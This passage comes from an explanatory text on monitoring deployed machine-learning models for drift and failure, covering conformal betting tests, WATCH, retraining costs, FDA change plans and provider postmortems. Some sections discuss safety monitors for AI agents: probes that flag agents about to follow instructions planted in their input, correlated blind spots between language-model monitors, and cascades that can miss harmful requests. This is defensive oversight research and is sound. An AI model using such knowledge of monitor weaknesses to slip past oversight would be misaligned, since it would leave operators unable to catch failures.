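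The formula becomes unstable when s is barely larger than q, because it divides by s − q, which is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a judge model to compare two language models on biology questions. The first model's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The difference s − q was 0.09 for its answers and 0.38 for the other model's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both, the corrected result put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Without correction, it appeared 13 points behind. A team that compares this year's system with last year's, using last year's error rates for both, could get the ranking wrong in the same way.

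The formula also fails if the monitor flags nothing, because with f = 0 it gives a failure rate of zero or less. Zhang and colleagues point this out for the ordering agent, which had 23 defects.

The remedy is to measure q again, but estimating a false-positive rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled normal cases. By labelling 1,800 cases chosen at random, the team could measure a 4% failure rate directly, to within 0.9 points. The correction therefore saves labels mainly when the error rates are stable enough to reuse, which is doubtful after a shift.

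Another method starts from a labelled sample of current cases and uses the monitor only to refine it:

estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample).

If the monitor is poor, the weight λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the labels. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put the first model ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points instead of 4.8.

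### How to test a monitor

A team can find many of these weaknesses by testing the monitor on conditions it wasn't built for. For example, the team can copy a month of logs, inject a fault into the copy at a known time, such as switching weights to kilograms or removing a ward's records, and run the monitor on both versions. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes after the fault and the monitor raises no alarm on the original logs.

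In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 altered streams, but only 694 (87%) passed the check against an unaltered copy. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers. Chance may explain some of that spread, because each threshold was the 97th percentile of 50 quiet streams and so depended on the highest one or two.

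The test should use as many cases as the monitor will see in practice, because small batches weaken detection and can cause false alarms. A monitor that passes with 5,000 records may be useless in a clinic that sees 50 patients a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the PSI often gave false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 records.

Injecting faults tests a monitor only against faults that somebody thought of. Replaying past failures is more realistic, provided the monitor receives each record only when it would have arrived at the time. For example, a label that took 90 days to arrive has to stay hidden for 90 days in the replay. However, there are few failures on record to replay. If there are six, a monitor that catches only 61% of such failures still has a 5% chance of catching all six. Engineers may also have designed the monitor with those six in mind.

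To test for shifts that nobody planned, the team can hold out a site or a period. With data from seven hospitals, it can build the monitor on six, test it on the seventh, and repeat this with each hospital held out in turn. It can also build the monitor on data up to 2024 and test it on data from 2025. As in the D3M tests, tuning the monitor on the held-out data would make the result look too good.

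Whatever the test, the result should be a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. The team sets the threshold on normal data, say for 5% false alarms, freezes it, and then measures both rates on the new data. An AUROC is not enough. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out an instruction planted in the data it reads. One had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. (The 38 cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.)

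The team needs enough normal cases to set the threshold. If it uses the highest of n normal scores as the threshold, the chance that more than 5% of future normal cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ⁿ. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% will exceed it, the team needs 59 cases. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. The cases have to be independent, so 59 readings from one patient aren't enough.

A monitor's detection rate can change even when its false alarm rate stays steady. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested how well monitors predict a robot's failures after its tasks change. With false alarm rates near 10%, a fixed monitor caught between 39% and 92% of failures, depending on the set of tasks, while one that kept learning caught 79% to 97%.

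### Combining monitors

Monitors fail in different ways, so a team might run several. But extra monitors bring more false alarms, as extra features do. Gao calculates that five independent 5% chances of a false alarm give a 22.6% chance of at least one. A fair comparison therefore has to include both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The table covers two monitors that each catch 80% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate, assuming normally distributed scores.

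| Arrangement | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80% | 5% |
| Alarm if either fires, independent monitors | 96% | 9.8% |
| The same, with each threshold raised to give 2.5% false alarms | 91% | 4.9% |
| Alarm only if both fire, independent monitors | 64% | 0.25% |
| Alarm if either fires, identical monitors, raised thresholds | 70% | 2.5% |

Two independent monitors with raised thresholds catch 11 percentage points more than one monitor does, at about the same false alarm rate. If the two are identical, they work like a single monitor with a raised threshold. Most real pairs are somewhere in between, and two language models may be closer to identical than you would expect from models made by different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. If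 two monitors' misses were that strongly correlated, the 96% in the second row would fall to 84%.

A better model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as capability rose. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of judge tended to err in the same places, and combining them helped little. A team will probably get more from monitors that use different information, such as a check on the data feed, a rule about the ward and a small random audit.

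Another arrangement is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute handles the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a monitor that uses more. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either alone, though the error bars were wide. This limits the compute used and the extra false alarms. But the second monitor never receives a case that the first rates as clearly harmless. If the first stage were the probe that averages over all words, Flash might never receive most of the harmful requests in long inputs.

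## Should a monitor adapt to change?

After a harmless change, a person or software has to reset the monitor. An *adaptive monitor* updates its reference data, weights or thresholds during deployment, while a fixed monitor keeps the ones it had at release.

Suppose the hospital opens a geriatric ward, which permanently raises the mean age of the model's patients from 62 to 67. The team tests the model on the new ward and finds that it works. A fixed monitor on age will still raise an alarm every day. Somebody will probably mute it, as Meta's engineers did with their completeness alerts. If a data fault later adds another five years to every age, nobody will notice, because an alarm that is always on can't signal a second change. An adaptive monitor would treat 67 as normal after a few weeks and could then detect the fault.

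The argument for a fixed monitor is that software can't easily distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. A monitor that adapts to a new ward will also adapt to a failure that lasts long enough or develops slowly enough.

### A slow decline

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% at release and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. The monitor raises an alarm when the rate is at least 1 point above its baseline. The table ignores random variation.

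| Baseline | Largest rise measured in the first year | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Previous month | 0.2 points | Never |
| Average of the previous three months | 0.4 points | Never |
| Average of the previous nine months | 1.0 point | Month nine |
| Rate at release | 2.4 points | Month five |

After a year the error rate is 7.4%, and the monitor that compares each month with the one before has detected nothing unusual. An average of the previous *n* months lags behind the current rate by 0.1 × (n + 1) points, so the gap reaches the limit only with a baseline of nine months or more. But a nine-month baseline would also take nine months to adjust fully to the geriatric ward.

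The team can avoid part of this conflict by letting the baseline for age move while keeping the one for errors fixed, because age describes the patients, whereas the error rate measures harm. A moving baseline on the inputs could still miss a sensor that slowly loses accuracy, so the team should also compare the inputs with the release data, say once a quarter.

### Windows that change length

Many adaptive monitors compare recent data with a sliding window of slightly older data. Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* that small windows overreact to noise and large ones delay detection.

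ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", adjusts the length of its window based on the data. The window holds recent values, for instance a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one. As new values arrive, ADWIN splits the window at many points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the oldest data. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

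In a common version, the difference has to be at least

√((2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2n/δ),

where n is the number of values in the window, σ² is their variance and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The quantity m depends on the sizes of the two parts, with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

In the slow decline, with 10,000 labels a month and δ = 0.05, the window would grow for about nine months. By then the error rate in its newer half would be 0.9 percentage points higher than in its older half, enough to trigger a signal. With 1,000 labels a month, the signal would take about 20 months, and the error rate would have reached 9%.

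ADWIN can therefore catch a decline that a month-by-month comparison misses. However, it then discards the older, better months, so its new baseline is already worse than the one at release. If nobody acts on the signal and the decline continues, each further signal resets the baseline to a worse level. An operator who uses ADWIN on errors should keep the error rate from release and compare the current rate with it at every signal.

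### Tests by betting

ADWIN has to correct for the many comparisons it makes. Tests by betting allow for continuous checking in another way, and Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use them to decide when a model needs retraining. In one common version, the software does three things whenever a label arrives:

1. It gives the case a score for how badly the model did, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the label.
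2. It turns the score into a *conformal p-value*, which is the share of cases so far, including the new one, that have a larger score. (It breaks ties at random.) If the new case has the tenth-largest error out of 100, p is about 0.1.
3. It places a bet on p. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each case multiplies that wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Choosing −1 is a bet that p will be small, 1 is a bet that it will be large, and 0 means not betting. The bettor has to choose before seeing p.

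If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the model starts making unusually large errors and every p is 0.1, then with ε = −1 each case multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and it passes 100 at the 14th case. Real p-values vary more. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the wealth would typically take about 27 cases to pass 100.

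The accumulated wealth is called a *conformal test martingale*. Its guarantee, known as Ville's inequality, is that if nothing has changed,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

If the alarm threshold is 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often the team checks it.

Here, "nothing has changed" strictly means that the cases are *exchangeable*, that is, every order of the same cases is equally likely. A weekly pattern or a run of similar patients breaks this assumption even if the model works as well as ever.

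Vovk and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned to predict quality ratings for white wines and then received red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100 and signed errors, which show whether a model guesses too high or too low, the median delay was 70 red wines for a random forest model and 55 for a neural network, whose accuracy suffered most from the switch. With absolute errors, the delays were 222 and 88. For a third type of model, at least a quarter of the runs with absolute errors raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines. A test that measured only how far each wine was from the training data took 29 wines, but it would have raised an alarm whether or not the predictions got worse.

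### Late changes and the new normal

The bettor usually loses money while nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, so the two together reduce it to 84% of what it was. A bettor who always chooses ε = −1 typically loses about 4% per case. After 100 cases without a change, the wealth is around 0.01, and raising an alarm takes 28 cases instead of the 14 in the earlier example. After 1,000 such cases, it takes about 150. Practical strategies lose money more slowly because they spread their bets, but they still have this problem.

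One remedy is to compare the bettor's current wealth with its lowest earlier value, as if the betting had started at the best possible moment. This method, a CUSUM chart for bets, reacts faster to late changes but gives a weaker guarantee, because a threshold of c ensures only an average of at least c cases before a false alarm. A threshold of 100 could therefore produce a false alarm every 100 cases on average, so operators need a much higher threshold.

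In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the original method's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the number of cases before the change. Their alternative starts a new bet at every case and combines all the bets, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that number. In one simulation with a late change, the original method took about 350 times as long to detect it. The proofs assume independent cases and a single abrupt change, so they don't cover a slow decline.

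The standard method adds every new case to the set that later cases are ranked against. One of Vovk and colleagues' three test runs stopped gaining wealth after roughly 900 red wines, once the absolute errors on red wines had filled enough of that set. They describe the red wines as having become "a new normal". The monitor had already raised its alarm by then, but a weaker change might become part of the reference data before the wealth reaches the threshold.

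### WATCH

A conformal test also raises alarms about harmless changes, since any departure from exchangeability can trigger one. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by letting the monitor adapt to changes in the inputs while it keeps testing for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

WATCH does this by weighting the earlier cases, as in importance weighting. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. It is off by about one day for younger patients and four days for older ones. The share of older patients then rises from 10% to 50%, while the model's accuracy within each group stays the same.

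For a new older patient whose error is typical of that group, about five out of 100 earlier patients had larger errors, all of them older, so the ordinary p-value is 0.05. Half of the new patients now have p-values below 0.1, and a bettor with ε = −1 would typically reach a wealth of 100 after about 33 cases. WATCH gives each earlier older patient a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The five patients with larger errors then account for 25 of the total weight of 100, so p is 0.25. Across all new patients, the p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bettor's wealth doesn't grow.

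In practice the new shares are unknown, so the software has to estimate them. WATCH begins with equal weights and, alongside its main betting test, runs a second one based only on how far each input is from its nearest neighbour in the training data. When the second test's result exceeds a set threshold, WATCH freezes its reference data and trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It gets the weights from the classifier's output and updates them as more cases arrive.

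The two tests together also suggest a cause.

| Inputs-only test | Main test | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | A covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | A covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Quiet | Alarm | A concept shift |

The second row can mislead. A concept shift that comes with new inputs, such as a new kind of spam, may set off both tests, and the team would then mistake it for an extreme covariate shift. A broken data feed can produce the same pattern.

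**Tests on harmless shifts.** Prinster and colleagues simulated every shift they tested, using three public datasets with numerical outcomes (medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials) and two sets of corrupted images. In the medical data, for example, they oversampled younger and better educated people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they still did after the shift. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm, but on average WATCH did not.

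On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary test, averaging 7.3 against 25.4 for handwritten digits and 12.2 against 34.3 for small photographs. It missed slightly more alarms on both sets, as one would expect of a test that adapts. On the most severely corrupted photographs, it was faster than the ordinary test. However, Prinster and colleagues had mixed some corrupted images into the data used to estimate the weights. An operator can't do that before the corruption appears, so these results are probably too favourable.

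WATCH treats a shift as benign if the prediction intervals remain reliable without becoming so wide that they include every possible answer. In the length-of-stay example, the average error rises from 1.3 to 2.5 days, and WATCH would widen the intervals and raise no alarm. That may be acceptable to a planner who uses the intervals, but a hospital that has agreed on a two-day limit for average error needs a separate monitor to track that error.

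The main test needs the true outcome, or label, of every case it uses, so its detection delays are counted from when the labels arrive. Only the inputs-only test can run without labels.

The first four versions of the paper claimed that the guarantee held for any shift the weights described correctly. The fifth version adds a condition, *bag sufficiency*, which lets a new case depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using a language model to review the theory.

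Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are coin flips. The third is another coin flip if the first two are equal, and otherwise it repeats the second. Each p-value is uniform by itself, but the second carries information about the third. A bettor who uses that information gains 8.3% on average whenever the second p-value is below 0.5, even though nothing has gone wrong, so the bettor's wealth is no longer evidence of a failure.

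The main use of WATCH assumes independent cases, which automatically satisfy the new condition, and the experiments are unaffected. But a hospital sees the same patients repeatedly and an infection can spread along a ward, so an operator can't simply assume that cases are independent.

The WATCH software departs further from the theory by freezing its reference data, so all later p-values depend on the same old cases and aren't strictly independent. Prinster and colleagues explain that the guarantee then also requires enough reference data to match the true distribution of scores, or a fresh reference set for every new case. The weights must be accurate too. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm about a shift when a simple classifier estimated the weights badly, but handled the same shift well when a neural network estimated them. The 1% figure is therefore a design target, which a team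 should check by testing the monitor on stable data.

### A fixed limit on the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid the question of which changes to adapt to by testing only for harm. Before release, the team computes an upper confidence bound U on the model's error rate. After release, it computes a lower bound L on the error rate so far, which it updates as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when

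L > U + tolerance.

The lower bound remains valid however often the team looks, unlike an ordinary confidence bound.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on images of digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits and drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently cause an alarm, but distorting their position and shape did, though to a person that change looks the least serious. The test used no input monitor, so there was none to adapt to the harmless changes.

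The baseline is fixed, but the quantity compared with it can be slow to change. When the data keep changing, L is a bound on the average error rate since release. In the slow decline, that average takes until month ten to rise by 1 point, and by then the current rate has risen by 2. The average also responds slowly to a sudden failure after a long good period. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes 112 days to exceed 6%, even with perfect measurements.

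Starting a new test at every time step fixes the dilution, but it takes much more computation and gives a weaker guarantee on false alarms. Prinster and colleagues compared both versions with WATCH on simulated concept shifts, with a tolerance of zero. In the first two columns of numbers, the allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm is 1%. In the last two, the limit is one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average. The figures are average delays, measured in cases.

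| Dataset | WATCH | Error limit | WATCH with restarts | Error limit with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detects the shift three to five times as fast in the first comparison. With restarts, it is clearly faster only on the superconductor data and ties on the bicycle data. But it needs far less computing time, under a second compared with one and a half to four minutes. The ordinary conformal test was as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights help avoid unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection of concept shifts. The comparison also gives the error limit less information, since it tracks only whether the true value fell outside the prediction interval, while WATCH uses the size of the error.

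Newer methods keep the fixed limit and improve the measurement. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to test whether the expected loss exceeds the limit at any time step, instead of on average since release. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method detects larger rises in loss sooner on average, as an operator would want.

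*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs fewer true labels. At each step it gets one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, whose labels a second model guesses. The monitor uses the true labels to correct the bias in the guesses. In a test on photographs that gradually got noisier, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. This monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a method using only true labels did so at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none during the test. The gain is modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. An operator who accepted only a lower chance would wait longer for an alarm.

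This monitor is partly adaptive, because it recomputes how much weight to give the guesses from the last 60 steps. But the limit stays fixed, and the true labels keep the estimate unbiased whatever the weight. Adapting the measurement this way is much less likely to hide a decline than adapting the baseline.

### Wait, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

An alarm leaves the team with four main responses once it has ruled out a broken feed.

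Waiting makes sense when the cause is known, temporary and not very harmful, like the flash sale at the online shop. The team should set a date to stop waiting. If the error rate is still high after the sale ends, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it. It works when the model still ranks cases correctly. Suppose a new admission policy multiplies every patient's odds of intensive care by 2.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of 20%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a true risk of 49%. The patients' order hasn't changed, and multiplying the predicted odds by 2.25 corrects every prediction. The team can estimate that one number from a few hundred labels, far fewer than it needs to train a model. One number isn't enough if the policy affects some kinds of patient more than others.

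Retraining is the usual response to a lasting concept shift. It requires labels from after the change, and those labels can be misleading if treatment has prevented the outcomes the model predicted. A model retrained on them will underestimate the risk of similar patients, and doctors who trust it may then treat fewer of those patients.

Retraining can also hide a slow decline. After each retraining, the team usually gives the monitor new reference data and a new baseline error rate. If each new model is slightly worse than the last, the monitor will not raise an alarm. The error rate limit should therefore stay where it was at the first release, unless people openly decide to change it.

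Withdrawal means switching the model off or replacing it with an earlier version or a simple rule. It is the right first step when serious harm is likely and staff have a safe fallback, and it gives the team time to find the cause. Going back to an earlier version helps only if the new version introduced the problem, and if the outside world has changed, the earlier version may perform worse.

### When retraining is worth its cost

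A calculation can show whether retraining is worth the cost. Suppose the hospital's model makes 12,000 predictions a month, its error rate has risen from 5% to 7%, and each error costs $50 in staff time. The 240 extra errors cost $12,000 a month. If retraining would remove three-quarters of them, it would save $9,000 a month. If training and testing a new model cost $40,000, the rise in errors would have to last about four and a half months without retraining for the new model to pay for itself.

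The team may not know whether the error rate has really risen. If it has, and the change lasts a year, retraining gains the hospital 12 × $9,000 − $40,000 = $68,000. If it hasn't, the hospital loses the $40,000 it spent on retraining. Retraining at once is worthwhile only if the probability of a real rise is above 40/108, or 37%. The 11% from the earlier 100-week example is well below that.

For a steady decline, the team can work out a schedule. Let K be the cost of retraining and g the amount by which the monthly cost of errors grows each month. If retraining restores the original error rate, retraining every T months costs an average of

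K/T + gT/2

per month, which is lowest when T = √(2K/g). With a rise of 0.2 points a month, g is 0.002 × 12,000 × $50 = $1,200, so the best interval is about eight months. If retraining cost only $5,000, it would be about three.

After eight months, however, the error rate is 1.6 points above its starting value, which exceeds the 1-point limit. Retraining every five months keeps the error rate within the limit but costs about $11,000 a month instead of $9,800. Staff time is also the wrong measure of errors that injure patients, so the hospital should set the limit first and then choose a schedule that meets it.

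Some tools recommend retraining automatically. Two detectors by Tziouvaras and colleagues identified drift on wireless networks better than ADWIN and CUSUM did. One of them trains a small classifier on the original labelled data, then trains it further on the deployed model's most confident predictions for new data. It recommends retraining if the classifier's performance differs enough between the two stages. The paper calls the result of this comparison an expected utility score, but it includes neither the cost of retraining nor the expected benefit. The labels for the new data also come from the deployed model, so a pure concept shift would leave the score unchanged.

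### Predetermined change control plans

For a medical device, retraining can also require permission. In the United States, a manufacturer usually has to submit a change to the FDA before releasing it if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review planned changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

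Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a reissued version in August 2025. Under the guidance a plan has three parts:

- A description of the modifications, which states what will change, whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether every site gets the same update.
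- A modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The vendor of the hospital's deterioration model might plan to retrain it once a year on new records from general wards. The protocol could require a test on 2,000 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. A new version would have to detect at least as many deteriorations as the first authorised version, without flagging more patients. If it failed, the vendor would keep the old version. Extending the model to children would need a new submission, because the plan has to stay within the device's intended use.

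Such a plan allows the model to adapt while the standard stays fixed, but only if the vendor chooses the right version to compare each update with. Suppose the protocol instead allowed each version to miss 0.5 percentage points more deteriorations than the one before. After five updates, the model could miss 2.5 percentage points more than the version the FDA reviewed, even though every update had passed its test.

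A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If an alarm reveals an unexpected failure, a repair outside the plan may need a new submission, and the hospital has to decide whether to use the faulty model in the meantime.

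## Do the methods carry over to language models and agents?

Most of the monitors described so far track a model that returns a number or a category, such as a patient's risk of needing intensive care. Suppose the online shop sets up a chatbot on a rented language model and later lets it issue refunds. A question about how to return a jacket has many good answers, so the shop has no single right answer to compare the chatbot's reply with. The chatbot also words its replies differently each time, and it may get the same question right one day and wrong the next even though nobody has changed anything. The company that runs the language model can update it without telling the shop. Each refund also takes several steps, so an early mistake can cause later steps to go wrong.

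*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes this last problem using a task's horizon, the number of dependent steps an agent has to get right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Benchmarks mostly use short and medium tasks, while agents in production typically run about ten times longer, so an agent with good test results can still fail often in use.

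Long tasks also magnify drift. If the success rate per step falls from 99% to 98%, the success rate for a 10-step task falls from 90% to 82%, and for a 100-step task from 37% to 13%. Multiplying the per-step rates in this way gives estimates that are too low for agents that notice and repair their mistakes, and too high if one error makes the next more likely.

### Replaying a fixed set of prompts

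The simplest check on a rented model is to send it the same prompts every day and compare the answers. Any change in the answers then comes from the system or from chance. This check can detect a vendor's new release, which an input monitor would miss, but it doesn't detect changes in what customers ask.

To rule out chance, the team has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which deals with moving an agent to a new model, counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the old setup. According to the paper, a test of what an agent says it will do can also miss a change in what it does.

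Suppose the shop replays 200 prompts. The chatbot always gets 160 of them right and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is 90%, but the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points could be chance. If the shop runs every prompt ten times before an update and ten times after, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, and a drop of 4 points is clearly real.

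The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, used replay and initially reported that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. All the test numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't, and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". Neither version could do the task, so the drop in measured accuracy came from a change in the model's usual answer.

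The study also reported that less of GPT-4's code ran as written, but the June version had added formatting marks around the code, and the test counted that as a failure. Both versions are long out of date. Still, the study showed that a model's behaviour can change a lot in three months under the same name. The criticism shows why a replay set needs cases whose right answers differ from one another, and a grading rule that reflects what users care about.

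### Grading a sample of real conversations

Replay covers only questions that someone thought of in advance. To learn how the chatbot handles the rest, the shop can grade a random sample of real conversations. It first has to split "a good reply" into yes-or-no questions for the grader, such as whether the chatbot stated the return period correctly or whether it promised a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The earlier calculations for audits then apply to each yes-or-no question.

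The shop should sample whole conversations, because messages in the same conversation tend to go wrong together. If it grades m messages from each conversation and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n messages are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten messages from each of 100 conversations and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 grades are worth about 180.

Human grading is slow, so many teams use a judge model and check it against a sample graded by people. Suppose people grade 500 conversations and find 50 bad ones. The judge flags 30 of these, along with 20 good conversations. It agrees with the people 92% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would agree 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, is 0.56 for this judge and zero for one that passes everything. The judge misses 40% of the bad conversations and flags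 4.4% of the good ones. The team needs these two error rates to correct its overall count of bad conversations, and the correction works only as long as the rates stay stable.

They may not stay stable, because the judge is usually a rented model too. The shop can keep the 500 graded conversations and have the judge regrade them after every update. It should also have two people grade some of the same conversations independently. If the two graders often disagree about what counts as a bad reply, the shop has to clarify the question before it can measure anyone's accuracy, including the judge's.

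### Summaries of what people use a chatbot for

Providers of large chatbots may not want their staff to read users' conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system called Clio that lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups so small that they could compromise people's privacy, and analysts see only the rest.

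Such summaries are the closest thing to an input monitor for open-ended text. If the shop's customers started asking its chatbot about skin rashes from a new fabric, a new group would appear with a description that a manager could understand. A PSI on the text couldn't provide that description. But the groups only describe what people talk about, so they don't show whether the answers were right. A technical fault affecting 1% of conversations on every topic would not form its own group, and a serious problem affecting only a few people may fall below the minimum group size.

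### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a provider can miss a decline in its own model. Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

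From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Someone who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again with the next message. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September.

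On 25 August, Anthropic engineers installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, and it corrupted some replies. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong there, so someone who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and software then picks at random among the most probable ones. In December 2024, Anthropic engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable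 words. This bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. It also depended on what else the chip was computing and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the August change there on 4 September, then did the same for two other models that the bug might have affected.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, declared the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

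Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and gave the new version to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, which Anthropic attributes partly to noisy evaluations and partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. If Anthropic had sent a 500-question benchmark through the live service in mid-August, about four questions would have reached a wrong server. Even if all four answers had been wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by 0.8 points, which is within the usual 3.5-point margin of error for a score of 80%.

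The complaints were also hard to interpret. The faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. On Amazon's cloud service, for instance, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. And when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change in traffic, because the company had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes.

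Afterwards, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and began testing for unexpected characters before each release. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, promised to run evaluations continuously on the live system, and planned tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their examples had helped isolate the faults.

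### Later accounts from providers

Seven months later, it happened again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users noticed and objected, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
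- On 26 March, an update was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25. Weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations then showed a drop of 3% in one of them, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

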